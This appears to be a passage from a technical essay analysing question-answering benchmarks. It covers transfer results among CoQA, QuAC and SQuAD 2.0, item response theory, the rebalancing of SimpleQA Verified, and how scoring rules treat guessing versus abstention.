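| CoQA only | 31.2 | | 38.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 34.3 | 41.4 | |

CoQA and QuAC are both conversational and have almost the same share of yes/no questions, but a system trained on CoQA scores about half as high on QuAC as a system trained on QuAC. Two datasets can therefore have similar shares of yes/no questions without being interchangeable.

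Much of that loss may come from answer length. Answers average 2.7 words in CoQA and 15.1 in QuAC. If a system returns 2.7 words, all within a 15.1-word reference answer, its F1 is 2 × 2.7 / (2.7 + 15.1), or about 30 out of 100. The reverse case gives the same result. The actual scores are 31.2 in one direction and 29.1 in the other. The match is partly luck, because answer lengths vary and a fifth of QuAC's questions have no answer. But a system could find the right part of the passage most of the time and still get scores this low.

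The other results fit this explanation. SQuAD's answers are about as short as CoQA's, and a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scores 41.4 on CoQA. A model trained on QuAC scores 29.1, although QuAC, unlike SQuAD, has conversations and yes/no questions.

QuAC also has more questions than CoQA that call for an explanation or a description. Kim and colleagues put "non-factoid" questions at 54% in QuAC and 38% in CoQA. The CoQA figure equals the combined share of "yes", "no" and "other" in the answer-type table, so less than a fifth of CoQA's questions need more than a name, a short phrase, a number or a yes or no.

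The SQuAD-trained system scores 26 points lower on CoQA than one trained on CoQA. Augmented DrQA gained about 11 points over plain DrQA from yes/no questions, and BiDAF++ gained about 4 from seeing two earlier turns. If the SQuAD-trained system missed similar gains, these two differences account for about 15 of the 26 points, and differences in the passages and questions could account for the other 11.

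Yatskar concludes that direct transfer doesn't work, but the result for a CoQA-trained system on SQuAD 2.0 is weak evidence for this. The system scored 38.1, which is 12 points below what a system would get on the development set by always abstaining. But CoQA has so few unanswerable questions that the system had little chance to learn to abstain. If it never abstained, all 38.1 points came from the 49.9% of questions that have an answer, and its F1 on those was 38.1 / 0.499, or about 76, close to the 78.8 that DrQA got after training on SQuAD itself. If it correctly abstained on a tenth of the unanswerable questions, its F1 on the answerable ones was about 66. In either case, it may have been fairly good at finding answers.

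### Whether SQuAD 2.0 is an easy test set

Sen and Saffari trained a copy of BERT on each of five datasets and tested every copy on all five. Each row is a training set and each column a test set:

| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
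| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

Models trained without SQuAD scored up to 53.5 on it, while no model scored above 21.6 on QuAC without training on it. Sen and Saffari took this as a sign that some test sets are easier than others.

The share of unanswerable questions better explains the difference between 53.5 on SQuAD 2.0 and 21.6 on QuAC. Always abstaining earns 50.1 on SQuAD 2.0's development set, only 3.4 points below 53.5, and two of the four outside models score lower than that baseline. On QuAC, where about 20% of questions are unanswerable, the best outside model beats constant abstention by a similarly small margin. The difference between the two scores is therefore weak evidence of how hard the questions are.

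Sen and Saffari tested BERT with the whole question deleted. The points it still scored don't depend on understanding the question, so a fairer comparison counts only gains above that score. The last column shows the gain of the best model trained on another dataset as a share of the gain from training on the dataset being tested.

| Test set | No question | Best outside model | Trained on the same dataset | Distance covered |
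|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 75.6 | 15% |
| TriviaQA | 30.4 | 46.7 | 58.7 | 58% |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 | 39% |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 21.6 | 33.3 | 11% |
| NewsQA | 13.4 | 41.1 | 60.1 | 59% |

By this measure, transferring a model from another dataset to SQuAD 2.0 looks almost as hard as transferring one to QuAC. The percentages are rough because the no-question scores come from models trained on the same dataset they are tested on, and a model trained on another dataset might score differently without a question. Still, they reverse the impression given by the raw scores. Transfer to SQuAD 2.0 is probably hard because its unanswerable questions can differ from answerable ones by a single word, and no other dataset here prepares a model for that.

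A model trained on SQuAD 2.0, by contrast, transfers well. It scores highest on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and NewsQA among models not trained on the dataset being tested. Its lead is large on NewsQA, where it scores 41.1 against 24.7 for the next best.

Sen and Saffari also counted how many of the five models answered each question correctly. For more than half of SQuAD's questions, at least three models were correct, and Sen and Saffari again interpret this as a sign that SQuAD is easy. But abstaining is correct on half of SQuAD's questions, so models that abstain often would produce the same pattern.

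### Pretraining on another dataset

Direct transfer tests whether one dataset can replace another. Researchers can also ask whether training on one helps a system learn the other. Yatskar trained BiDAF++ on one dataset and then continued training on the dataset used for the test:

| Final training and test | No other dataset first | QuAC first | CoQA first | SQuAD 2.0 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
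| QuAC | 60.6 | | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| CoQA | 67.6 | 68.0 | | 69.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 72.5 | |

Transfer improved scores in five of the six combinations, and the best combination for each dataset added 2.1 points on average. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that the datasets have something in common despite their different profiles. SQuAD helped most on CoQA despite having virtually no yes/no questions, and CoQA, which has hardly any unanswerable questions, helped most on SQuAD 2.0. The models probably carried over a general ability to connect a question with the right part of a passage.

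The gains are small, though, and the simplest explanation for some of them is that the system trained on more text. Yatskar also gave SQuAD's separate questions to the conversational systems as a conversation, in random order. A better arrangement might have produced larger gains.

Chen and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about such gains. They had DrQA answer questions using all of Wikipedia, without telling it which passage to read. When trained only on SQuAD, it answered 24.5% of a set of film questions exactly. Adding training data for that set and two others raised this to 36.5%, but further training on the film questions alone was enough to reach 34.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from extra data of the same kind, and probably not from the other tasks.

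Training on several datasets at once has also had mixed results. Miller and colleagues used their new test sets to evaluate systems trained on six question-answering datasets. The best of these, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only system on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, but many of the others did no better than their SQuAD scores predicted.

### Differences between questions of the same type

All of these comparisons treat questions with the same type of answer as alike. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, analyzed SQuAD 2.0 question by question instead, using the answers of 161 systems to all 11,873 development questions. They give four examples that show how much a type can hide. All four official answers are noun phrases:

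| Question | Official answer | Systems with an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| "Who did the Normans team up with in Anatolia?" | "Turkish forces" | 64% |
| "Why did the demand for rentals decrease?" | "demand for higher quality housing" | 47% |
| "What reform was attempted following the Nice Treaty?" | A 16-word phrase about reforming EU law | 0.6% |
| "what are two examples of types of Turing machines?" | Two of the six types in the passage | 0% |

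The Normans question is legitimately difficult because the passage also mentions an Armenian state that some Normans served. The problem with the Nice Treaty question is the length of the official answer. Only one of the 161 systems matched it exactly, but the average F1 was 55, so many systems found the right sentence. On the Turing machine question, a system can name two correct types and still get no exact match.

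Rodriguez and colleagues used item response theory, a method that test designers developed for school and university exams. It estimates the skill of every system and the properties of every question at the same time, from nothing but a table of right and wrong answers. The probability that a system with skill *θ* answers a question correctly is

*p* = *λ* / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *β* is the question's difficulty. The discrimination *γ* determines how sharply the probability rises as skill passes that difficulty, and *λ* is the ceiling on that probability for any system.

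For the Normans question, *β* is −1.41, *γ* is 8.01 and *λ* is 0.939. A system with a skill of −1.0 has a 90% chance of answering correctly, and one with a skill of −1.8 has a 4% chance. The question therefore separates systems with skills below −1.41 from those above it very well, but it is useless for comparing two systems that are both far above it.

A negative *γ* means that weaker systems are more likely to be right than stronger ones, which usually points to a bad question. The rentals question has the lowest value in SQuAD 2.0, −9.63. According to the passage, the number of good rental units fell as demand for better housing rose. The passage doesn't mention a fall in the demand for rentals, so a careful system might well abstain and be marked wrong.

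Rodriguez and colleagues examined 60 questions from different parts of the range and found that errors were much more common among those with negative discrimination, though the three judges agreed only modestly on which questions were flawed. The estimated ceilings also suggest that few questions are seriously defective. About 5% have a ceiling below 0.43, which is similar to the 3.4% to 5.3% that hand checks of the unanswerable questions suggest are mislabelled.

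In the same study, Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether a profile's statistics can predict which questions a system gets right. They hid 10% of the 1.9 million responses and trained simple models to predict them from various kinds of information. The question's identity was a strong predictor. Features of the text, including question and passage length, answer length and whether the question has an answer, were weaker. This is direct evidence that such statistics don't capture much of what makes a question hard. Whether a question is answerable does matter, since it was one of the two clearest patterns when the team mapped the questions using ten dimensions of difficulty.

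Rodriguez and colleagues compared system rankings from samples of the development set with each other and with rankings from the test set. Rankings by estimated skill were slightly more consistent than rankings by accuracy at every sample size, and the advantage was largest in small samples. The advantage disappeared with the full development set, where the correlation with the test ranking was 0.953 for exact match and 0.950 for skill.

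An evaluator can save work when testing a new system by choosing questions with a high value of *γ*² × *p* × (1 − *p*), which measures how much information an answer gives about skill when the ceiling is 1. This value is highest for questions that separate strong systems from weak ones sharply and that the new system has an even chance of getting right. Choosing questions this way ranked systems more accurately than choosing them at random, except with the very smallest samples. Choosing the hardest questions was worse than choosing at random, because most systems fail them.

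Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, extended the method to 29 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 but not CoQA. For each dataset, they trained 18 language models and saved each at five stages of training, which gave 90 sets of answers. They then placed all the questions on one difficulty scale. SQuAD 2.0 was among the five datasets with the hardest questions, whereas Sen and Saffari had taken its high transfer scores as a sign of the opposite. It also has many very easy questions, so few of its questions are close to its average difficulty.

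Datasets with span answers best separated strong models from weak ones. Vania and colleagues suggest this may be because a passage contains so many possible spans that a lucky guess is unlikely. They don't take the result as proof that span questions are the best test of understanding. Quoref, another span dataset, was more useful than SQuAD 2.0 for telling the best models of 2021 apart.

Placing 29 datasets on a single scale assumes that one number can represent a model's skill on all of them. The transfer experiments give some reason to doubt this, although Vania and colleagues avoided the most obvious problem by training every model on each dataset before testing it on that dataset.

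Researchers now apply these methods to language models, mainly to make testing cheaper. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) adapts the choice of questions to each model and uses continuous scores, which would suit F1, with its partial credit, better than marking every answer right or wrong. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) addresses the cost of testing on many benchmarks at once.

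## SimpleQA Verified: a benchmark rebalanced by answer type

Reweighting adjusts for a lopsided mix of answers after a test, but choosing which questions to keep can change the mix beforehand. Google researchers used this second method in 2025 to make SimpleQA Verified, a rebalanced version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 set of short factual questions. SimpleQA supplies no passage, so it tests recall from training rather than reading comprehension. Its scores aren't comparable with scores on SQuAD or CoQA, but all three benchmarks involve choosing which answers to test and in what proportions.

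### How SimpleQA got so many dates

Paid trainers wrote the questions for SimpleQA, the benchmark introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Each question had to have a single answer that would never change, and a second trainer had to reach the same answer independently. The first trainer also saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. ChatGPT later classified 32.8% of the answers as dates and 24.1% as people.

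The rules probably favored dates because dates are short, don't change, and are easy for a second person to confirm, and because models often get obscure ones wrong. Kalai and colleagues use learning theory to show that some errors are unavoidable on facts that appear only about once in the training data, whereas regular patterns such as grammar don't have this problem.

Some trainers also seem to have reused a question formula. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Google's revision, reports 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, which make up 2.8% of SimpleQA and about 8% of its date questions. Counting answer types can't reveal this repetition, because 119 versions of one date question add as much to the count as 119 date questions on different subjects.

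### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues removed more than three-quarters of the questions and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step. They calculated F1 over questions instead of words, as in Natural Questions. F1 almost equals the percentage of correct answers for a model that tries nearly every question, as Gemini 2.5 Pro does.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
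| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Allow only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect website owners' limits on AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove disputed answers other than numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove disputed numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
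| Accept a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The two similarity steps also caught groups of similar questions on subjects other than Colombian towns. The original set had eight questions about the codes of Indian transport offices and seven that asked for the season and episode of a *South Park* event. The next step removed 809 questions, regardless of quality, because they relied on websites whose owners restrict how AI companies may use their pages.

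By the time Haas and colleagues turned to answer types, 57% of the questions were already gone.

Accepting a range of values for numeric answers raised Gemini's score by 1.9 points without removing any questions, a larger change than the rebalancing produced. SimpleQA's original grader required a number to be correct to the last significant figure. When asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, a model that answered 8,333 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. The new rule allows about 1% either way for most medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones, but still requires small counts to be exact. The gain amounts to about 20 of the 1,073 questions, or a tenth of the 201 with numeric answers.

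### What the rebalancing changed

Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, lists the answer types in the finished benchmark on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. The original shares come from Wei and colleagues.

| Answer type | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 32.8% | 22% |
| Person | 24.1% | 20% |
| Number | 15.3% | 19% |
| Place | 9.9% | 15% |
| Other | 18.0% | 25% |

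The new shares are more even but not equal, perhaps partly because there were too few place questions. Splitting 1,218 questions equally among five answer types would require 244 about places. SimpleQA started with about 430, and if the earlier steps had removed the same proportion of every type, about 184 would have remained. That is 15% of 1,218, which matches the share of place questions in the finished benchmark, so Haas and colleagues may have kept every place question they had left.

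Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 55.0 to 54.0 in this step, but the change can't be attributed to the new mix alone, because the step also changed the difficulty. When Haas and colleagues had to choose which questions of a type to remove, they kept the hardest ones, judged by whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered them correctly.

The change in the mix of answer types alone could plausibly have moved the score by a point in either direction. About 15% of the questions' total weight shifted from dates and people to other types. If Gemini scored 10 points higher or lower on those types than on dates and people, the shift would have raised or lowered its overall score by 1.5 points.

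Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 1,020 of the 1,855 questions before the step and about 658 of the 1,218 after it. It had therefore been right on about 57% of the 637 questions that Haas and colleagues removed, barely more than the 54% for those they kept. Perhaps the difficulty filter selected questions that were hard for the three older models but not especially hard for Gemini. Or the filter may have lowered Gemini's score, and the new mix of questions partly offset the drop.

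In the last step, Haas and colleagues filtered by difficulty and changed little else. They removed 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, and Gemini's score fell by 2.8 points. To measure the effect of the answer-type mix alone, they would have had to remove questions at random within each answer type.

Filtering by difficulty may also have favored some models over others. Compared with the original SimpleQA, scores on the new version were 3.5 points lower for GPT-4o, 4.0 lower for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 lower for Claude Sonnet 4, all statistically significant differences. GPT-4o was one of the three models used for the filtering, and the two Claude models are successors to another. Selecting questions that a model or a similar one has already failed lowers that model's score. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point, even though an earlier Gemini model was also used for the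 filtering.

### "Not attempted" and "incorrect"

A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, as is naming both players, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

Let *c*, *i* and *n* be the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the F1 used for Natural Questions simplifies to

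F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

An incorrect answer adds 2 to the denominator and an unattempted question adds 1, so both lower the score, but an error lowers it more. Wei and colleagues point out a loophole in which a model always gains by guessing when it is more than 50% sure, and the true threshold is even lower. Replacing a refusal with a guess that has probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever *p* is greater than F1/2, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 of 0.556, a model gains by guessing when it is more than about 28% sure. A weak model with an F1 of 0.2 gains when it is more than 10% sure.

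Two models with almost the same F1 on SimpleQA Verified can behave very differently:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave over four times as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4. A penalty of 1 point per error would close the loophole, and Claude Opus 4 would then score 2.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash −41.3. Wei and colleagues note that the size of any such penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

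Haas and colleagues kept the F1 formula but changed how the grader treats hedging. A response that listed several possible answers without choosing one could count as incorrect under the old instructions. It now counts as not attempted, which lowers the F1 score less.

Epoch AI, by contrast, reports only the percentage correct. When Epoch AI gave models only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, so it could have scored at most 18%, however much it knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added a line to each question describing the test as "a guessing game" with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it tested again, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the older scores. The new scores better measure how much a model knows, but they no longer show whether it can tell when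 it doesn't know.

Comparisons of SimpleQA Verified scores therefore depend on the prompt and the scoring rule. Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, gives plain accuracies of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haas and colleagues had measured 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap of 17 or 18 points between the models is a real improvement.

A different scoring rule can change which model ranks first. On AA-Omniscience, another test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model in April 2026, at 57%. On the benchmark's main score, which subtracts points for wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33 and GPT-5.5 had 20.

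### Equal shares or the users' own mix

Haas and colleagues balanced the answer types so that a specific weakness, such as trouble with dates, would not unfairly lower a model's score. If a model does 20 points worse on dates than on everything else, this lowers its overall score by 6.6 points with SimpleQA's mix of answer types and by 4.4 with the new one. A third of SimpleQA's answers were dates only because of how trainers wrote the questions, so there was no good reason for dates to count that much.

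There is no good reason for questions about dates to count exactly as much as questions about places unless people ask about both equally often. A developer who wants to know how often a model will mislead its users needs test questions in the proportions that users ask them. If a third of users' factual questions were about dates, a weakness on dates should lower the score a lot.

Three of the five researchers behind SimpleQA Verified also worked on FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions chosen to cover facts that many users look for. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) report the set's breakdown by topic and answer type, but they don't try to make the shares equal. They left out yes/no questions because a model can guess the answer. The same rule would remove a fifth of CoQA's questions.

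FACTS Parametric doesn't match users' questions either. Cheng and colleagues chose the least common of the eligible topics, because popular ones are too easy, and then kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. The benchmark is therefore a sample of the hard and obscure things people ask, and its mix of answers could be quite different from that of ordinary questions.

Published answer-type profiles also depend on how accurately the answers were labeled. In one FACTS Parametric example, the question is about the record of the boxer Cristian Mijares, and the answer, "59 wins, 9 losses, and 2 draws", is labeled "Person". SimpleQA Verified inherited the labels that ChatGPT had assigned to SimpleQA, so any mistakes in those labels carried over into the balancing.

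The two approaches rank models in much the same way. Eight models appear in both papers' results, and seven of them come in the same order by F1. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, which is last of the eight on SimpleQA Verified and sixth on FACTS Parametric. It was right on about 37% of the questions it attempted in both tests, but it attempted 34% of the questions in the first and 55% in the second. It ranks higher on FACTS Parametric mainly because it refused less often. The two benchmarks also differ in topics and graders, so this is only weak evidence that the mix of answers doesn't matter.

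The results table in *SimpleQA Verified* gives only overall scores. A separate score for each answer type would largely settle the disagreement, because readers could weight the types as they see fit.

### How often makers justify their questions

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it matters because users care about whether a model can do mathematics rather than how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. For SimpleQA, the claim would be that a model with a high score is generally reliable about facts. Wei and colleagues don't claim this, and they leave open whether models that give correct short answers also write long responses with fewer errors.

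Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers, most of them recent, that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the papers define what they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions are contested, so only about 41% of all the papers have a definition that most researchers would accept. They also found that 53.4% of the papers offer some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

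Benchmark makers often choose questions for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers, they used only readily available material, and in another 27.0% they relied on it in part. Only 17.1% of the papers drew any questions at random from a defined set. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score doesn't predict how well the model will handle large numbers.

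These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, so it may miss benchmarks that companies release on their own.

Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone revising a benchmark explain each change and report results on both versions. Haas and colleagues did both, and their table of steps lets readers check their work in unusual detail. Bean and colleagues also ask for estimates of uncertainty, which only 16.0% of the papers used when comparing results. These estimates matter more after a large cut. For a model that gets 55% right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 points with 4,326 questions and 3.1 with 1,000, so GPT-5's lead of 0.4 points over o3 on SimpleQA Verified is very weak evidence of a real difference. For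 the 220 or so date questions alone, the margin is 6.6 points. A tester checking whether a model is weak on dates would do better to use the date questions that Haas and colleagues removed, excluding those about Colombian towns.
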